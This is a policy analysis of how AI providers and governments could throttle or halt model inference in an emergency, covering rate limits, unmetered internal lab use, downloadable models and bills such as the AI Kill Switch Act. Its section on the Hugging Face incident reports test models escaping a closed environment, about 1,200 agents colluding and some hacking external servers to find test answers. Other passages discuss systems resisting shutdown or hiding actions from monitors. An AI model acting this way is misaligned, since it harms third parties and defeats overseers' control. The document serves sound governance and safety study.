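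The alternative is to ensure that essential users can manage without the model. O'Brien and colleagues would require contracts to include backup plans, which could rely on an earlier model, ordinary software or a person. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises CIOs to consider such interventions in their supplier contracts before any law requires it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that a shutdown plan must identify the functions that have to continue by independent means.

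Other researchers would prevent the dependence from forming. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a safety rule that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe emergency shutdown. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends forgoing some uses where a failure could spread through connected systems.

A backup is better protection than an exemption, because it also works during an ordinary outage and when the model itself is faulty. But it costs money every year, because the hospital would have to keep enough nurses on duty who can sort referrals by hand, which may be part of the expense it bought the model to avoid. A provider would probably need both, giving essential users a reduced allowance while they switch to their backups.

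### Retries and the backlog

Each cut would set off a surge of retries. In the earlier example, a 90 per cent cut turned 1,000 requests a minute into 2,800. Halving the limit instead would have produced 2,000. Starting with the smaller cut would put less strain on the servers that check limits and give customers time to adjust their software before the next one. The provider would have to let each surge die down before cutting again, or the surges would add up.

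Agents may handle refused requests worse than simple programs do. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that throttles and adjustable quotas help keep a service available but reduce the quality of agents' work. It lists coordinating such limits across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem. If the provider refused requests from one agent in a team of five, the other four might wait or carry on without its results.

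Restoring the service would bring a second surge. Suppose a provider cuts the insurer's limit from 500,000 input tokens a minute to 25,000 for six hours. About 3,300 letters pile up. When the limit is restored, the insurer can clear them in under nine minutes by running at almost 14 times its usual rate. If thousands of customers did the same, their combined requests could overload the provider just after the emergency ended.

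Ramp limits can prevent this, so the provider should loosen them last. With a low starting amount and a ramp step of 5,000 tokens a minute, the insurer would take about 42 minutes to clear its backlog and would peak at less than half the speed.

### Would a slowdown hurt defenders more than attackers?

Some security specialists think that restricting AI models does more harm than good. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models whose providers watch for abuse, because they can download models that are only a few months behind and remove the safeguards. If so, a general throttle would mostly slow defenders.

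Defenders have also complained about restrictions. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) warns that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack. After the June suspension, the security vendor Vidoc Security pointed out that a model built to help defenders had become unavailable almost immediately, for reasons outside the defenders' control.

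These complaints are mainly about losing a model or having it refuse certain questions. A throttle leaves the model's abilities intact and reduces only how much customers can use it. A team investigating one break-in might manage with a tenth of its usual limit, but a team checking millions of lines of code before a release would fall behind. A tightened ramp limit is a more serious problem for the first team, because it blocks the jump in use that comes in the first hour of an attack. A provider that took step 2 during a wave of break-ins would have to exempt security teams, or at least raise their limits quickly on request.

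Saxe's argument about attackers is persuasive when the danger is a criminal gang that can choose its tools, though a slowdown might still delay the gang. It does not apply when the danger is the provider's own model acting autonomously, as OpenAI's test models did in July 2026, because nobody is choosing between models and reducing the model's inference directly reduces what it can do.

There is more agreement on targeted measures. Saxe wants broad access combined with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response, and throttling a suspicious account within minutes would be a form of rapid response. A general cut is most useful before the provider knows which accounts to target, so it should last only as long as the search for them. In the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the company limits prompts for several months while it identifies the attackers and adds new restrictions. During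 those months, defenders outside the exempt group would have less AI to work with, and attackers would have time to find another model.

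## How much AI use lies outside customer limits?

Customer limits do not cover AI developers' own use of their models, or downloaded models that people run on their own machines. No company publishes a full breakdown of how much inference falls outside these limits, but figures on revenue and computing power allow a rough estimate.

### A rough map

The best sales figures come from the confidential prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, as described in two Chinese reports. The company's revenue in 2025 was almost $4.6 billion. About $3.8 billion came from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscribers (金融界, *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”*, 2026). Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds were $2.16 billion, or 47 per cent of revenue, up from 11 per cent in 2023 (龙, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). If all the cloud sales were usage-based, Anthropic's direct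 API sales made up the rest of the usage-based revenue, about $1.6 billion, or 36 per cent of total revenue.

These shares measure revenue rather than inference. Subscriptions brought in 17 per cent of revenue but probably used a larger share of the inference, because a heavy user on a flat fee can use inference worth many times what they pay. The shares may also have changed a lot since 2025. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to pass $65 billion in 2026. It also explains that OpenAI counts some cloud sales differently, so the same calculation for OpenAI would not be comparable.

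Computing power is a better guide for OpenAI. In 2025 the company used about half of its computing power for research and half for serving its products, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. That total presumably leaves out the copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these copies would add about 25 per cent to the total, or 50 per cent at most.

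For every 100 units of computing power that OpenAI used, about 50 served customers under its own limits and about 50 went to research, which no customer limits covered. About another 25 units served customers under Microsoft's limits. If OpenAI had cut off all its own customers, 75 of the 125 units, or 60 per cent, would have kept running. If Microsoft had cut off its customers too, the share would have fallen to 40 per cent.

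Much of the research share is training, which an emergency throttle is not meant to reduce. But some training includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and learns from the attempts that score well. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* calls this kind of training "inference-heavy". How much of OpenAI's research share was inference is unknown.

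| Kind of use | What limits it | Best figure for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The developer's rate limits and spend caps | Anthropic: about 36% of 2025 revenue |
| Subscriptions | Five-hour and weekly caps | Anthropic: 17% of 2025 revenue |
| Cloud hosts | Mostly the host's quotas | Anthropic: 47% of 2025 revenue; OpenAI: equal to about 25% of its own computing power |
| Resellers and gateways | Their own limits, and those of the company that runs the model | None |
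| Developers' internal use | No published limit | OpenAI: up to half of its 2025 computing power, training included |
| Downloadable models | Whatever the owner of the machines decides | None |

The API and cloud figures already include what resellers buy from developers and cloud hosts. Downloadable models are a separate category, and nobody has measured their use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest includes downloadable models, but also the systems that choose posts for social media feeds, which are irrelevant to the emergencies considered here.

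### Models at work inside the labs

Anthropic has published the most about its own use of AI. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and studied how they used Claude Code. It concluded that AI was radically changing their work (Anthropic, 2025). By June 2026, Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

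Claude has also started to do some of the intellectual work in Anthropic's research. Anthropic compared the next step Claude would have taken at difficult moments in real research sessions with the step a human researcher chose. Claude's choice was at least as good 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

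An outside check came in November from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

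None of these measures counts tokens, and a company could write 80 per cent of its code with a model and still use far less inference than its customers do. But the measures do show that companies use their models internally for serious work, and that this use is growing. If it grows faster than sales, customer limits will cover a shrinking share of total AI use.

Internal use also includes models that customers can't get. METR saw performance data for both released and unreleased models. Developers test a new model on their own machines before they sell it, so customer limits don't apply at that stage. A very capable model can be dangerous then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said that models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

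### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's case is the best documented. In May and June 2026, the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. One was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, but more capable.

In July, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' maximum capability, it left off the safeguards it uses for customers. The tests ran in a closed environment with no direct internet access, but the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

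About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone shared messages with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These numbers come from an outside investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, cited in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

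The public learned about it in stages:

- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack. It had also reported the attack to the police, before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.
- On 21 July, two days after its own alarm and a day after it made the connection, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it.
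- On 28 July, OpenAI added that the more capable model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. It had since deactivated and encrypted the model.
- On 26 August, OpenAI published its full account.

Customer limits had no bearing on any of this. The agents belonged to OpenAI's own test, so they had no usage tier, spend cap or weekly allowance. If OpenAI had cut every customer's limits by 90 per cent on 10 July, the tests would have carried on, perhaps with more chips to spare. (OpenAI's later 30-minute rule is not a usage limit either.)

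A cap on the tokens an agent could use on each test task might have helped. According to OpenAI, agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the incident, and some turned to riskier methods as they used more. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. A cap would have stopped many agents while they were still stuck. But the agents pooled their work, so another agent could have continued where one ran out of tokens. A tight cap would also have partly defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the models could do with plenty of effort.

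It is unclear whether any developer sets internal quotas for safety. Developers are short of chips and must ration them among their own teams, but they do so for budget reasons. OpenAI's accounts of the incident describe stronger isolation, closer monitoring, and training models to stop when a task is impossible, but do not mention a quota.

For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all inference in which a model can use tools. A company that monitors all of that inference can presumably count it too, and with a count for each team or project, it could set a limit.

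### Models that anyone can download

While it was under attack, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). No AI provider could have slowed that model down, which was useful in this case because a general throttle would not have slowed the defenders.

The insurer could do the same by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. Its program would send each letter to those computers, so the insurer would need no account with a provider and would get no 429 errors. The model's developer would not know how many letters the insurer had summarized, or even that the insurer was using the model.

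A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American businesses widely use downloadable Chinese models and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

The committees closely examined three companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to the report as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That is just under one a second, which is small for a company of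 Airbnb's size. Three companies are too few to estimate a national total.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, so Alibaba has no usage limit to lower or billing to stop. But Airbnb runs Qwen on machines that belong to a US service provider, which could switch them off. Some use of downloadable models therefore has a host that could slow it, although the host may know only that a customer has rented chips, not what is running on them.

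How much this matters in an emergency depends on how good the models are. Downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and the gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag in hacking ability is similar. The House committees cite a September finding by an American developer that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the Zhipu model's safeguards.

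A throttle on a new closed model might therefore hold back criminals for four or five months, until a downloadable model could do the same things. That is long enough to fix much vulnerable software. But a throttle would offer little protection against attacks that older models can already carry out. The committees cite South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks in a few days that autumn, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

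### When refused requests go elsewhere

A request that one developer refuses may go to another, because a gateway such as Vercel's can automatically send it to the next model on the customer's list of fallbacks.

Suppose the insurer used a gateway and Anthropic cut the insurer's limit to 25,000 input tokens a minute. About 20 of the 30 letters would still go to Claude each minute, and the gateway would send the other 10 to GPT or Gemini. The insurer might not notice. But if thousands of customers' requests were rerouted this way at once, Anthropic's cut would cause a noticeable surge in traffic at OpenAI or Google.

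Some customers might not come back after a slowdown. 龙 reports from the prospectus that most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of its 2025 revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has also committed to billions of dollars of computing power. If it slowed its service, it would keep paying for the idle chips and would be tempted to give them to its own researchers, whose work no customer limit covers.

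Customers can move work to a second company only if they have an account and enough quota there, and the company has spare chips. Its ramp limits may also restrict a sudden increase in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a chip shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for the long inputs that agents work with. If the second company's chips were already busy, the new work would mostly displace that of existing users, and total inference there would hardly rise.

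A simple formula puts coverage and movement together:

net reduction = covered share × cut × (1 − share that moves elsewhere)

Suppose that 60 per cent of inference is subject to the limits of companies taking part in a slowdown, that they cut this inference by 80 per cent, and that a quarter of the work they refuse moves to services outside the slowdown. Out of every 100 units of inference, the companies refuse 48, but 12 of those run elsewhere, so the net reduction is 36 per cent.

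The three inputs are assumptions, not estimates, and so are the other figures in this table:

| Who takes part | Covered share | Cut | Share that moves | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large company | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Several companies | 60% | 80% | 25% | 36% |
| Nearly everyone | 90% | 80% | 5% | 68% |

As more companies join, coverage rises and a smaller share of use moves elsewhere, because customers have fewer other services to switch to. From the top row to the bottom, coverage grows four and a half times and the net reduction more than eight times. A company that acts alone bears most of the burden of a slowdown and achieves rather little by it.

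The formula leaves out customers who open more accounts with the same company. The House committees report, for example, that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models.

### The strongest models are in few hands

The arithmetic so far counts every unit of inference equally, but an answer from Airbnb's assistant is much less dangerous than one from a model that can break into a company's network. If only the strongest models can cause an emergency, the relevant figure is the share of those models' use that the limits cover. That share could be high even if limits cover only a small part of all AI use.

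The strongest models run in few places. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world total, their share would reach about 80 per cent within five years, though Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. They rent most of their machines from a few large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

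The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act evidently think a few companies are the right target. Their bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It presumably would not cover Airbnb's customized Qwen.

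This is a good argument when the danger comes from customers misusing a new model. When a closed model first goes on sale, every customer reaches it through the developer, a cloud host or a reseller, so a handful of companies could slow nearly all of that use. This control helps less as downloadable models catch up over the following months.

Customer limits are a weak basis for emergency throttling when the danger comes from a model still under test, because they cover none of its use. But the developer runs the tests itself, so it can stop them without refusing any customers. OpenAI stopped such tests in July, but only after its models had been inside another company's systems.

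## Who could order or coordinate a slowdown across companies?

A company that slows its models alone may just send its customers to competitors, so a serious slowdown would need someone with the power to slow several companies at once. Nobody in the United States clearly has that power. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to creating it, because it names throttling as something the government might require.

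### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill's text of 13 July 2026, from the U.S. House of Representatives, contains two lists of measures. The first is compulsory. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write rules requiring companies to be able to:

- stop a model's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
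- shut it down.

Throttling appears only on the second list, of measures that DHS "shall consider" requiring, so DHS could leave it out of the rules. If DHS included it, a company might have to be able to throttle a model's inference rate, users' access to it or the computing power it gets. The sponsors describe their bill more strongly, as requiring developers to maintain the ability to throttle (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

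The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company offering the system must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a single model, the bill would not cover a new one. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, and the model had earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means a company's AI systems in general, Anthropic would easily qualify, with 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. DHS could clarify the phrase, since it would have to update the definitions every year.

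The bill probably covers cloud hosts too, because it applies to any company that operates a large enough model and sells access to it. It would then cover AWS, which controls the limits for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. A company that offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

### When DHS could give an order

DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

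- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

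The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. Lieu's office says it addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the problem that led to the June withdrawal of Fable 5, but neither fits it well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The Fable 5 case looks harder to fit because nobody had shown that the jailbreak had caused deaths, large losses or a loss of control.

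Before an incident, DHS could require a company to have a throttle but could not order it to use one. The company would apparently decide when to slow down, even though a partial measure makes the most sense at this early stage.

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and could order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The response "may include" anything on the compulsory list, so it could include a throttle. But the order would go to "the covered entity at issue". If Anthropic's model caused the incident, the text wouldn't clearly allow DHS to slow OpenAI's models too, even if thousands of Anthropic's customers were switching to them.

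The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". DHS would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical data.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one.

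### The penalties

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Anthropic expected its sales to pass $65 billion in 2026, and a company with that annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day. It could refuse to withdraw its models, pay the largest fine and still keep 89 per cent of its revenue. A lawsuit would probably be the stronger threat, since DHS could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

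The bill also forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a company ordered a 90 per cent cut but a defect kept the new limits from reaching its European servers, it could take four weeks to fix the problem without breaking the law. That allowance is reasonable for ordinary paperwork, but an emergency might be over by then.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. He has more influence than most sponsors because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, starting in January.

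### Would today's rate limits satisfy the bill?

Rate limits alone would not, although other controls that providers already have would fill some of the gaps.

| Ability | In the bill | What existing controls offer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Compulsory | Rate limits refuse new requests, but may leave running answers, queued batches and the company's own use |
| End users' access | Compulsory | Providers can disable keys and accounts; cloud hosts have to do the same |
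| Suspend an account or user | Compulsory | Easy for a business account, harder for one employee who shares its key |
| Suspend a pattern of use | Compulsory | A rate limit cannot recognize a pattern, so this needs monitoring |
| Shut the system down | Compulsory | Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, but not by using rate limits |
| Throttle the inference rate | For DHS to consider | Rate limits do this for customers who are near them |
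| Throttle users' access | For DHS to consider | Tiers and limits do this for each organization |
| Throttle computing power | For DHS to consider | The provider would have to take machines away from the model |

If DHS required a throttle, it would have to specify what the throttle must reduce. "Inference rate" could mean the speed of each answer. A provider might then slow its answers from 80 tokens a second to 40, and a customer could get the same total by running twice as many at once. It could also mean the limits themselves, but in the earlier example with three customers, halving the limits reduced use by only 29 per cent. A rule requiring companies to be able to halve *total output* within an hour would be much harder to satisfy on paper alone. Companies would need to rehearse the reduction, and DHS would need usage figures that providers do not publish.

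### How other powers compare

A legal power could produce a coordinated slowdown only if it could compel several companies to partially cut service within hours. The table compares the main candidates against these requirements.

| Power | Status in December 2026 | Partial cut? | Several companies? | Within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Law | Poorly suited | Yes, through separate letters | Yes |
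| EU AI Act | Law | Yes | Yes, in the EU | Unlikely |
| Chinese network restrictions | Law | Yes, by region | Yes | Probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Probably | Only companies with an incident | Possibly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
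| Anthropic's draft | Unintroduced draft | Unclear | Unclear | If a judge acts quickly |
| California's plan | Recommendations | Possibly | Probably | Yes, as proposed |

The US government has used only one of these powers, export controls, to take an AI model offline. The June letter took effect immediately but did not allow for throttling.

The EU's AI Act is broader. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. "Restrict" could plausibly include a throttle. But the Commission would normally evaluate the model before demanding measures against a systemic risk, and may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. This procedure is sensible for a disputed safety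 problem but slow for an emergency. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic in 2026, that would be about $138 million, roughly what the largest penalty under the American bill would total in a week.

The EU's authority also covers only its own market. Google gives its EU endpoint for Claude a separate quota, so it could cut that quota quickly, but European customers might then send their requests to the global endpoint.

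China has a blunt power that might work faster. Its Cybersecurity Law lets authorities, with the approval of the State Council (the cabinet), temporarily restrict network communications in particular regions during a major public-security emergency. This would slow access to AI services along with much else. Competing Chinese companies have also made narrower cuts at the same time. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, several of them, including Alibaba and Tencent, switched off photo recognition in their chatbots to prevent cheating. This was an easy case because the dates were known months ahead and the cut lasted only for exam hours.

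A proposed amendment before British legislators concerns shutting down data centres. A shutdown would stop an AI company's internal use of its models, which limits on customers don't affect. But a data centre usually runs many kinds of work, so cutting its power would stop an insurer's payroll as well as its AI summaries of letters.

### Bills that block models

Most of the other American proposals focus on whether a model is safe enough to release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive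 and has no binding federal safety standards. In September, a group of senators was negotiating a bill with a similar blocking power, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A power to block a model's release helps little if the danger appears after customers have started using it. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. Representative Sara Jacobs calls this a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her description mentions stopping models but not slowing them. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency orders would be available almost at once, while most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

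The same bill has a provision that is closer to a throttle, but it applies to research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models improve or limit the "inputs" to their development. Those inputs could include the inference that a developer uses to train and test new models. This power seems intended to control the pace of progress over months, and it would be a slow way to respond to an incident.

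Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated in Congress in October, would set higher thresholds than the Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths and $100 million. The government could block the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A judge in Washington would make the decision. But Anthropic's test could be met before any harm occurred, while the Kill Switch Act's thresholds for deaths and losses apply only afterward. The Act also has other triggers that require no damage.

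Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This is plausible, because in June the Commerce Department didn't need a judge or an estimate of the expected damage.

### State governments and informal pressure

California has done more on incident reporting than on emergency powers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but an order to slow a service would need authority beyond these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024, then revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

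The resulting plan came out on 18 November. It would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State officials consulted California's Office of Emergency Services, which suggests they were considering incident response as well as model licensing. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the plan describes several layers of intervention rather than a single switch. A throttle could be one of these layers. However, these recommendations do not by themselves give the state any new authority.

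State and federal orders might conflict. Trahan's revised bill and the SAFE AI Act would both set a federal minimum and let states go further. If DHS told a company to halve its inference and California told it to shut the model down, the company could try to cut off only Californians, but it might not know where a customer's employees were. In June, Anthropic faced a similar problem with nationality and withdrew the models from everyone.

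The White House has gained considerable influence over AI developers without a new law. An executive order in June 2026 asked them to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treats as licensing in practice. The administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In December, a White House group called the SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

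A president might get a slowdown by calling a few chief executives. If they agreed, this could be the fastest method. In June, though, Anthropic acted only after receiving a formal letter.

### What companies could do together

Companies have some ways to warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 also promised to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed, but Google, Meta and the US government did not, and the call set no common risk limits.

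Reports to governments are slower. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident. California's plan would cut the state's deadline for most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. Even 24 hours is much longer than a provider needs to change a quota. A report also doesn't require other companies to act.

A joint slowdown would also need, at least, a trigger that everyone recognizes, a common way to measure the cut, and a way to check that each company has made it. Neither the Forum's agreement nor the Paris Call seems to include any of these.

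Stock markets, which Gruetzemacher uses as a comparison, already have a shared trigger. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally pauses trading on all US exchanges for 15 minutes. The exchanges agreed on that number in advance, so they don't have to consult each other or debate whether the fall is serious. AI has no such index. A sudden rise in refused hacking requests at three companies might serve as one, but the companies would have to count those requests in the same way. A 2025 report from the research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, likewise calls for common ways to detect an incident and clear procedures for passing on warnings.

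It is hard to choose a fair measure of the cut. Suppose two companies agree to halve their customers' limits. If every customer at the first uses 95 per cent of its limit, use there falls by 47 per cent. If every customer at the second uses 40 per cent, use there doesn't fall at all, though both companies have kept the agreement. Counting output tokens would be fairer, but a token from a large model takes far more computing than one from a small model, so a company could meet its target by slowing only its small models. Computing power used for inference is probably the best unit for comparing companies, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to see. A drop in a data centre's electricity use would be decent evidence of a cut, but steady use would not rule one out, because the company might have given the idle chips to its researchers.

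Cloud hosts could do some of the checking, since they own many of the machines. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, and a developer might not want a competitor to audit it. The Kill Switch Act offers a more neutral method, in which government inspectors verify that a company has obeyed.

Competition law may also deter companies from agreeing on joint cuts. Authorities are suspicious when rivals agree to supply less, because cartels raise prices that way. A short slowdown to contain a real danger should be easier to defend than a price-fixing scheme, but a company's lawyers might not be confident enough to say so at short notice. It would be legally safer for companies to share a warning and then each decide separately how much to cut. But each would then have to guess whether the others were slowing down too, which would remove much of the benefit of coordination.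 A government order, or a law that expressly permitted joint cuts in an emergency, would largely solve this.

### The argument for giving governments the power

A company that slows down alone bears most of the cost and, by the earlier calculation, cuts total inference by only 8 per cent. Its executives could reasonably conclude that this is not worth doing. If every company reasons this way, none will slow down, even when all would prefer a joint slowdown to no slowdown.

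Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, accepts that the biggest companies want regulation, but argues that a duty has to bind all companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups complain that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Their complaint is mainly about transparency and testing, but it applies more strongly to throttling, because a company can publish a safety report without losing customers but may lose them if it refuses their requests.

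Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also think it would be good for business. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that developers who can reliably stop their systems will be able to sell them for riskier work. A hospital choosing between suppliers might prefer such a system, but it might also worry about buying one that the government can switch off. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about whether businesses could keep operating during a slowdown or shutdown.

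### The argument against orders without review

An official who can cut off an AI service can do so for a bad reason or on bad evidence. In June, the Commerce Department acted within about a day of a warning from a company that invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Whichever side was right about the jailbreak, millions of people lost access before anyone outside the government could test its reasoning.

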